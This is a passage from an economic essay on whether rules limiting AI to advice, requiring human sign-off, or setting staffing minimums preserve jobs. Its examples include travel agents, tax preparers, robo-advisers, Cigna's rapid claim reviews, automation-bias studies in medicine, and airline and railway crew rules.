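Travel agents did worst of the three. Their employment fell by about 70 percent between 2000 and 2021, according to Perk's *How online booking has changed the travel agent landscape* (2023). The pandemic was still disrupting travel in 2021, but much of the fall came before it. In the United States, the number of women working full time as travel agents dropped from 79,000 in 2000 to 50,000 in 2003, then ranged from 39,000 to 60,000 over the next four years, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). There were about 74,100 agents of both sexes in 2014, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent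 jobs by 2024*.

The internet was not the only cause. After the attacks of September 2001, travel agencies' output fell by 13.1 percent in a year and their working hours by 7 percent. In 2002, output barely changed but hours fell by another 13.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Agencies may have been catching up on cuts they had put off, and internet-only firms, which need no local offices, were taking a larger share of the business. Airlines also stopped paying agencies a flat commission, as Vault points out. An agency that loses its commission has to charge the traveller or earn less, and either makes it harder to compete with a free website.

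The official forecast Travel Weekly reported attributed job losses to both online research and online booking, so the figures do not show how many jobs a ban on machine booking would have saved. A ban would probably have saved some, because telephoning several airlines and hotels to book is tedious. But finding a suitable flight used to require an agent's help, and once travellers could do that themselves, many would have booked by telephone without an agent.

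Travel agents kept some of the work that customers found hard to do alone. In 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *Travel agents find routes to survival* reported that booking for routine trips, such as a yearly flight to see a grandmother, had moved online, while some travellers still wanted personal service. The online agency Expedia had started offering customers a live agent.

### Tax preparers

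Tax software at first replaced pencil and paper more than it replaced preparers. A 2005 report by John Guyton and three colleagues, summarised on the Tax Policy Center's *Peter S. Lee* page, found that the shares of American taxpayers using software and using paid preparers had both risen, while the share doing their own taxes without software had dropped sharply.

The software was also much cheaper than a professional. TaxProf Blog (2010) describes a physician assistant who had paid an accountant about $500 a year and switched to a $40 program. That season, returns prepared at the offices of H&R Block, the largest chain, were down 9.4 percent by the end of February, and its rival Jackson Hewitt expected a fall of 17 to 19 percent. TaxProf Blog also attributes the drop to high unemployment, free help and a decline in loans against expected refunds.

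The IRS, the US tax authority, counted 1.23 million paid tax preparers in 2004, 0.98 million in 2010 and 0.66 million in 2013. The fall after 2010 is hard to interpret because new IRS rules in 2011 changed who signed a return, so some people may have left the count while doing the same work. The 20 percent fall from 2004 to 2010 is better evidence of a real decline, but even then preparers were becoming more consistent about how they signed.

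Tax preparers have still kept many customers. In a poll of 2,000 taxpayers for TaxSlayer Pro's *Study*, 37 percent used a professional, and many had switched to one when their finances became more complicated. TaxSlayer Pro sells software to preparers, so it benefits when they look popular.

Comparing countries gives the advice-only rule some support. Where income tax filing is automatic, paid preparers tend to help only people with complicated income, whereas in the United States people of all kinds use them, according to Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025). Taxpayers who use American software must still gather documents, answer questions and take responsibility for the result, and many people would rather pay someone than do this. Automatic filing removes both this work and the need for advice. But countries with automatic filing may have simpler taxes, which would reduce the need for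 preparers anyway.

### Financial advisers

Fisch, Turner and Labouré define robo-advisers as automated online services that give financial advice and also manage customers' investments, so these services act as well as advise. They typically charge 0.25 percent of the investor's money a year, compared with about 1.25 percent for a human adviser. On $100,000, that is $250 instead of $1,250.

Yet Americans came to rely more on human advisers as robo-advisers spread. Survey figures in Morningstar's *Advisory Services* show that the share of investors relying on an adviser rose from 35 percent in 2009 to 47 percent in 2022, while the share managing their own investments fell from 41 to 24 percent. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Financial advisers in demand in digital age* reports that the United States had 321,000 personal financial advisers in 2023 and that official forecasters expected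 375,900 by 2033.

Kumar (2024), in *Implications of Market Structure on the Financial Advisory Industry*, argues that robo-advisers caused some of the growth. Prosperous states attract both kinds of adviser, so a simple count could mislead. Kumar therefore used a federal payroll tax credit for start-ups that began in 2016. After it took effect, more robo-advisers opened in states that required little capital from advisory firms than in stricter states. Kumar compared how the number of human advisers changed in the two groups between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that each extra robo-adviser in a state added roughly 640 to 800 human advisers, as firms hired more and lost fewer. The lower figure is about 5 percent of a typical state's total.

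Investors who used a robo-adviser were also more likely to use a human adviser. This fits the idea that cheap automated services introduce people to investing, and that some of them later want help with complex planning, such as for a pension or an inheritance, which robo-advisers don't do.

However, the estimate seems too large, since it implies that five new robo-advisers would increase the number of human advisers in a state by about a quarter. Low capital requirements and a tax credit for start-ups could also have helped new firms staffed by people. Kumar found no sign that the two groups of states were diverging before the law changed, but the law could still have affected human advisers directly. Kumar also cites a survey study by Brenner and Meyll that reached the opposite conclusion, that robo-advisers replace human advice, though it looked at only one point in time.

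Human advisers gained customers while robo-advisers were both giving advice and making trades, though the robo-advisers may not have created any jobs. Travel agents, by contrast, lost most of their jobs to software that left the choice to the traveller. Employment seems to have depended more on what customers still wanted from a person than on whether the machine could act.

### People who go to court without a lawyer

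Chatbots now give similar self-service advice on legal problems. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used American court records to show that at least one side had no lawyer in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding cases brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades before that, the share had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. The share rose most in cases that require a long written complaint, such as civil rights cases, which suggests that help with drafting was part of the cause.

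More people representing themselves need not mean less work for lawyers. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins three times in four, while someone acting alone wins one time in four and puts in drafting effort worth $1,500. People then give up claims worth less than $6,000, file alone between $6,000 and $7,000, and hire a lawyer above that. If a chatbot cuts the drafting effort to $500, people file alone for anything between $2,000 and $9,000. Lawyers lose the claims worth $7,000 to $9,000, but nobody would have hired them for the new claims worth $2,000 to $6,000.

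The court figures suggest that many of the new cases are of this second kind. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares federal civil filings before and after the release of ChatGPT. Filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while filings by plaintiffs with a lawyer fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if the entire fall came from people who decided to file alone, it would account for less than half of the increase. Some of the fall also began before ChatGPT was released.

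Lawyers' incomes and employment have not collapsed either. Zhang and colleagues report that inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12.1 percent above its earlier trend in 2025. The number of lawyers employed by law firms was 4.1 percent above trend in 2024, down from 7.9 percent in 2022, when firms were still in a hiring boom. Companies did not bring noticeably more legal work in-house.

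The largest firms' revenue grew by 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if cheaper providers take the clients who care most about price, an expensive firm can charge the rest more. Its revenue can then rise even though it has less work for its lawyers. Zhang and colleagues add that clients were moving work to cheaper firms long before generative AI.

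### Laws that restrict the advice itself

Some laws do the opposite and protect advisers by restricting who may give advice. Most American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law. Anyone may explain what the law says in general, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. A chatbot could therefore explain how eviction works but not tell a tenant how to answer a landlord's lawsuit.

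Chatbots often give legal advice directly to users. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 chatbots with conversations based on 65 court decisions about unauthorised practice. The study classified 58.4 percent of the responses as legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. An AI model did most of the classifying and agreed only moderately well with human reviewers, so the exact percentage is uncertain. About four-fifths of the responses also suggested a lawyer or legal aid, so some users may become clients.

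Courts have yet to settle whether software can practise law. In a pending case, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". If that argument succeeds, calling AI a tool will have helped to open lawyers' work to it. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that a program for writing wills was practising law, and the state legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer.

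Therapists have newer protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or produce a treatment plan that the therapist has not reviewed. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. But the Act lets AI schedule appointments and process insurance claims. AI in a therapist's office may therefore take administrative actions but not advise clients, which protects the therapist's job but not the receptionist's.

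Illinois presented the Act partly as a jobs measure. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the department that licenses therapists, says the law protects patients while "protecting the jobs" of qualified providers. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

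California nearly joined them. Its bill's sponsors included a health workers' union and associations of therapists and psychologists, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

### Who bears the cost

The case for these laws rests mainly on harm to customers. Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review chatbot conversations, and they found incomplete and sometimes dangerous advice. Chatbots did not ask people hurt in car accidents about neurological injuries, and they told homeowners how to stop a foreclosure sale without finding out whether they could afford to keep the house. One chatbot asked an immigrant about overstayed visas and past arrests, although nothing said to a chatbot has the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer.

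Cohen-Sasson also found that among complaints filed by people without lawyers, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those that seemed to be AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others. The chatbots may have written worse complaints or encouraged people to file weaker cases.

But many of these customers could never have paid a professional, and without a chatbot they would often have no help. The four lawyers judged the chatbots against good legal practice rather than against having no help. Escher and colleagues favour enforcing the rules, but they acknowledge that lawyers complain about unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year.

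It is less clear that chatbots mainly help the poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. But the number with waivers still rose by about 30 percent, because there were so many more plaintiffs overall.

A ban on therapy chatbots may harm patients more than it currently protects jobs. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill. If therapists in such an area can see only 70 of every 100 people who want an appointment, a chatbot could serve the other 30 without taking a client from any therapist. The ban would start to protect jobs only if so many people preferred the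 chatbot that therapists had hours to fill, and by then it would deny a cheaper service to far more people.

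## Does a person who must approve the AI's advice still do the work?

Illinois's sign-off rule for AI therapy lets a therapist use a treatment plan drafted by AI after reviewing it, but the review could last an hour or a minute. In American health insurance, such reviews can be very short.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many American states, an insurer must have a doctor review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") lists the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software flags any claim that doesn't match the list, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches.

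Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. PxDx uses a fixed list rather than modern AI, but it recommends denials and a doctor must approve them, as an advice-only rule would require.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. They would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is the full-time work of about 72 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

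Yet PxDx probably didn't eliminate many reviewers' jobs, and a stricter rule might not have created any. A conventional denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimating this would save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 more claims. That is about $135 per claim, less than a conventional denial would have cost. If Cigna had needed a doctor to study each file, it would have had good reason to keep paying these claims, which would have been better for patients but wouldn't have employed more doctors.

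Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that it reviews these claims after treatment, so the process does not stop anyone from receiving care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

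An employer can also discourage reviewers from taking longer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who found mistakes in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong body part. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and avoided a near-certain denial. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on cases, and Day says her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. The files came from people rather than software, but a reviewer of AI advice would face the same pressure from an employer that measures speed.

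### Is pressing the button a decision?

In March 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx algorithm to proceed. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did this by using PxDx. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also doubted that a doctor could oversee the algorithm at all in 1.2 seconds.

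The ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna showed that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the judge dismissed those plaintiffs' complaints about the system. The case was still far from trial in August 2026, when the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to continue arguing into 2027 over whether the case can cover other customers.

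Regulators have also reached few firm conclusions. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who approved the software's output without reviewing it would struggle to comply with state law. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), the US Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator over bulk denials, which did not necessarily involve AI, and reached a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients.

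If other courts adopt the California judge's reasoning, a sign-off rule will require some effort from the person who signs. But the judge did not say how much effort is enough. An insurer could raise the average review time from 1.2 seconds per claim to 30 and argue that its doctors now decide. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that pace would take 2,500 hours, or about seven doctors instead of 72.

### California's SB 1120

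California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is a sign-off rule that specifically addresses AI. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically, make sure it considers the patient's own medical history, and let regulators inspect the software.

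These provisions could improve decisions, but they don't set a minimum review time or limit how many cases a doctor may approve in a day. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), doesn't either. The ban on software covers only denying, delaying and modifying care, so insurers seem free to let software approve requests. Insurers approve most requests for treatment, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), so this exception could cover most of the work.

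Much of the rule was also already law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) explains that California already prohibited anyone except a competent, licensed clinician from denying care as medically unnecessary. The lawsuit against Cigna relies on that earlier provision. If the allegations are true, Cigna's doctors were approving denials in about a second each while that provision was in force.

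There is no good evidence that SB 1120 has changed how many reviewers insurers employ. The guidance does not ask insurers to report reviewer numbers or review times, and Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence even on how much insurers use AI or how well it works. In September 2026 Cigna announced a plan to save $3 billion, partly through automation and more efficient employees (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*). This suggests Cigna does not expect human-review laws to stop it from saving labour, though the plan covers far more than claims review.

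### Does the reviewer improve the result?

An employer has a reason to pay for careful review if the reviewer improves decisions. Otherwise, the reviewer is only a cost of complying with the law, and the employer will try to keep the review as short as the law allows.

The largest summary of the older evidence, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), is unfavourable to reviewers. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

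The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Working together improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but the two together were right only 69 percent of the time because the people could not tell well enough when to overrule the AI.

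This weakens the case for using sign-off to protect jobs. As AI gets better at a task, human review stops helping and starts to do harm. Working with AI did bring gains when people were creating something, such as a piece of writing, but approving or rejecting advice is mostly a matter of making decisions.

### Why radiologists misused good predictions

An experiment with radiologists shows how a skilled person can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past cases. They saw each X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI estimated the probability of each possible condition and was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

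The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved assessments when the AI's confidence was high and worsened them when it was low. The radiologists also took slightly longer with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent of their opinion, although both were based on the same image. Suppose one patient in five has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four. The chance of pneumonia is then 50 percent. If the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, its agreement adds no information. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80 percent.

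Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to both. Suppose the AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays and gets seven of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 300, on which a radiologist working alone would make 30 mistakes. Giving the AI the 700 and the radiologist the 300 results in 37 mistakes. Now suppose a radiologist reviews all 1,000 with the AI's advice. The radiologist catches three of the AI's seven mistakes, but wrongly overrules it on 14 other confident cases and is misled into six extra mistakes on the 300 uncertain ones. The total is then 54.

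An advice-only rule would forbid the better arrangement, in which nobody approves the 700 confident cases. The rule would preserve 700 human readings but make the results worse. This is a stronger objection to the rule than its cost, because an employer could tell regulators that dropping the reviewer would help patients.

The best evidence that the person still does the work is the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers without more false alarms. The radiologists used the software in routine work, whereas the earlier experiment tested people who were new to the tool. But the trial did not include AI working alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists contributed.

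### Newer experiments

Experiments from 2025 mostly show the same pattern as older ones, with better AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) gave written cases to 70 American clinicians. Those with conventional reference sources scored 75 percent, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it after forming their own scored 82 percent. The AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it.

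Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people check factual claims online with and without AI predictions. People made less effort when the AI was confident, and they gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain claims to a person, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction in the rest added very little.

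The models in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026. A better model leaves fewer errors to catch, so a reviewer's wrong corrections can outnumber the right ones. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly changes five correct answers in every 1,000 answers reviewed. If the AI makes 40 errors per 1,000 answers, the reviewer removes 20 and adds five. If a later model makes six, the reviewer removes three and adds five, so the employer would get better answers without the review.

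### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows the suggestion is wrong. A person may act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as radiologists did with early mammography software.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced classified 45.5 percent correctly and the least experienced 19.8 percent.

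Training people to be critical of AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a chatbot on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but the first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent.

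These experiments contained far more errors than a good system would produce, and rarer errors are probably harder to catch. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a reviewer sees 60 cases a day, more than three days pass between errors on average. Few people can stay alert for that long when agreeing is nearly always correct.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The requirement can then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. If the algorithm fails, that person gets the blame instead of whoever chose to use it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight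 works, before adopting the algorithm.

His argument also weakens the case for requiring human sign-off as a way to protect jobs. A rule that reassures the public that people remain in charge may reduce pressure for measures that would keep more people employed.

### Review that catches errors

Green's criticism applies more to some kinds of review than to others. Reviewers can form their own opinion before they see the machine's, which gives them something to compare it with. An employer can also insert known errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers have a professional assess complex requests without an AI summary of the file or a recommended denial. They accept that this would save less time.

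AI can also check a person's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), describes a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians examined patients and made decisions as usual, while software from OpenAI and the clinics' owner read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

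The better forms of review also save the least labour. The clinicians in Nairobi still did the whole job, and a reviewer who assesses a file before seeing the advice does nearly all the original work. Advice-only AI can therefore preserve both quality and employment, but only if employers give up most of the time savings, and a rule that only requires approval gives them no reason to do so.

### Who pays for a mistake

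A person's approval has some value even if it does not improve accuracy. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, complain to the licensing board, or sue. But holding someone answerable is fair only if they had the time and authority to disagree. In September 2026 California's governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override decision software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Clinicians there still have the duty to decide, but not the added protection the bill would have given those who disagree with the software.

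Liability can give an employer a reason to pay for careful checking. Suppose a radiologist's full attention prevents one malpractice payment of $500,000 in every 10,000 scans. That attention is worth $50 a scan to the employer, enough to pay for 20 minutes at $150 an hour. The employer would then want a real review even if the law required only a signature.

The same calculation gives a different result for small insurance claims. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If an insurer wrongly denies a claim that would have cost it $135, and pays only when the patient appeals, the mistake costs it about $7 on average. Five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, so the insurer would lose money by checking even if every denial were wrong. Patients who don't appeal bear most of the cost of wrong denials.

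Liability therefore protects careful reviewers' jobs mainly where mistakes are expensive and the people harmed are likely to file claims, and only while the reviewers catch enough mistakes. If AI alone becomes safer than AI with a reviewer, an insurer might eventually charge less to cover the AI alone.

### From minutes to seconds

The table shows how many full-time reviewers an organisation needs to review a million cases a year, if each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. Any of the four review times could satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval.

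| Review time per case | Hours of review a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 166,667 | 93 |
| 1 minute | 16,667 | 9 |
| 10 seconds | 2,778 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 seconds | 333 | 0.2 |

If each review takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the organisation would need 60 million cases a year to keep all 93 reviewers employed. Cheaper service is very unlikely to increase demand that much. Some reviewers may have other duties, as radiologists do, but people hired mainly to approve cases would have little to do.

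Reviews can get shorter without anyone breaking the rule or deciding to stop checking. Each month without a serious error makes a slightly shorter review seem reasonable, and managers who compare reviewers' speeds tend to treat the fastest as the standard. Automation bias makes this easier, since a reviewer who trusts the machine doesn't notice what a longer check would have found.

### Juniors who only check

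Many professionals learned to judge work by doing it for years. A junior who only approves finished drafts gets less of this practice but needs the same knowledge to notice a mistake. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were the most easily misled.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), tested 52 mostly junior programmers as they learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without AI. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code, so checking and questioning advice can teach something. The experiment covered only one short task, so it doesn't show what happens over years of training.

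Experienced people may lose skills too. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the change, and the same doctors found them in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not use random assignment, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

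Shorter reviews also reduce the number of people who get any training. If people stay in an occupation for 30 years, an organisation with 93 reviewers must recruit about three a year to replace those who leave, while one with nine needs about one every three years.

Employers could pay juniors to do some cases by hand, as Wu suggests for radiology trainees. But a trained junior can leave for another firm, which benefits without paying for the practice, so each employer has an incentive to train too few.

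## How long do limits on machines last, and which ones keep people employed?

Under a staffing floor, an employer cannot save wages by shortening a review. If the law requires two people aboard a train, the railway pays both for the whole trip, however quickly one of them approves a computer's advice. Transport has had such rules for most of a century. One required a third person in the cockpit of large airliners. That job disappeared after computers took over monitoring the engines, although pilots kept control of the aircraft.

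### The third seat in the cockpit

In 1933 the airline Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some flights to make repairs in the air or at remote airfields, according to McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. The mechanic's job became that of the flight engineer, who controlled engine power and monitored fuel. By 1947 most American airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed these duties. But regulators were worried about a series of accidents involving four-engined aircraft, and in 1948 they required a flight engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

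The weight rule lasted 17 years. In 1965 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced it with a workload test, which required a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew could do the work safely. Manufacturers could now reduce the number of crew required by designing cockpits that left fewer tasks for the crew. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

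The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, tried to keep a third crew member by contract instead. The union argued, according to its own *Aviation's Safeguard*, that an extra set of eyes, ears and hands would help if a pilot collapsed or the workload suddenly rose. In 1970 federal arbitrators ruled that United's 737s would have three-person crews for the length of the next contract, and three smaller airlines followed. But Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977, and the settlement two years later left them with two-person crews. United flew its 737s with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

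Even while the third cockpit seat was secure, flight engineers could lose it to pilots. Both occupations claimed the position, and in 1961 the National Mediation Board, which handles airline labour disputes, decided one airline's case in the pilots' favour. A rule that fixes the size of a crew can leave two occupations competing for the same job.

### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, to fly with a crew of two pilots. Boeing was also designing its 757 and 767 for two. On older large jets, a flight engineer watched a panel of dials and adjusted the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. On the new Boeings, computers would monitor the engines and other systems and alert the pilots to problems on screens. The pilots would still decide how to respond, so this part of the system only advised. But Boeing also automated some of the adjustments, so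 the engineer lost work both to machines that advised and to machines that acted.

ALPA, the pilots' union, wanted three-person cockpit crews in all new jets. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981, after a deal with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The union argued that automation would shift the engineer's duties to the pilots rather than remove them, and would replace physical work with mental work that the manufacturers' tests did not measure. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-9-80, admitted that its method of counting observable tasks missed mental workload. A 1969 study by United and ALPA also found that the third crew member on a 737 spotted significantly more air traffic and missed procedures than either pilot.

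In July 1981, McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on any of the new jets. They found that aircraft with two-person crews had been at least as safe as those with three. They also pointed out that the engineer's panel faced sideways, which made it a poor place to watch for other aircraft.

Their safety evidence was reasonable but flawed. They emphasised that American airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, but that total included flights with three-person crews, so it doesn't show whether two-person or three-person crews were safer. The longer record of two-person jets is more useful, because airlines had flown them for about 15 years and they made 42 percent of passenger departures in 1980. But the accident databases were incomplete and inconsistent, and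 two-person aircraft tended to be smaller and to fly shorter routes.

The engineers' jobs disappeared gradually, as airlines retired the older jets that needed three people. Aircraft with two-person crews made up only about 24 percent of the American airline fleet in 1980. Boeing's two-pilot 747 entered service in 1989, while the cargo airline FedEx flew Boeing 727s with three-person crews until 2013. A young flight engineer in 1981 could therefore have had a long career, but hardly anyone could have entered the occupation by the time that career ended.

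When airlines put a pilot in the third cockpit seat, this was often the pilot's first airline job. Removing the seat closed that entry route, much as slower hiring has done in offices that use generative AI. It also cut cockpit labour per flight by a third, so airlines needed 50 percent more flights to employ as many people in cockpits as before. Air travel grew enormously, but the new cockpit jobs went to pilots.

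### Two people on a train

American railways have a similar dispute today. The average train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to a federal appeals court in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). If the number of trains had stayed the same, that would have eliminated 60 percent of the jobs aboard them. Of the two who remain, the locomotive engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

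The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first proposed a minimum train crew of two in 2016, three years after a train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, but a court overturned the withdrawal. The FRA issued a new rule in April 2024, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on 11 August 2026.

The Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union BLET praised it for doing so. Congress could still overturn the rule. A Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal it in September 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025).

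The rule still allows some trains to run with one person. Smaller railways may keep one-person operations they had already run for two years, and may start new ones after notifying the FRA if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railways need permission, which the FRA will give if one person would be at least as safe as two. The minimum also doesn't apply to trains run by remote control. First Coast Railroad has already asked to run trains with one person, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

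The evidence that a second person makes trains safer is suggestive at best. The FRA relied on research into how crews share mental work and on accounts from railway workers. One former engineer described a child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran onto the front of the locomotive and saved the child by waving a warning. The FRA also identified eight safety functions of a conductor that automatic braking systems do not perform.

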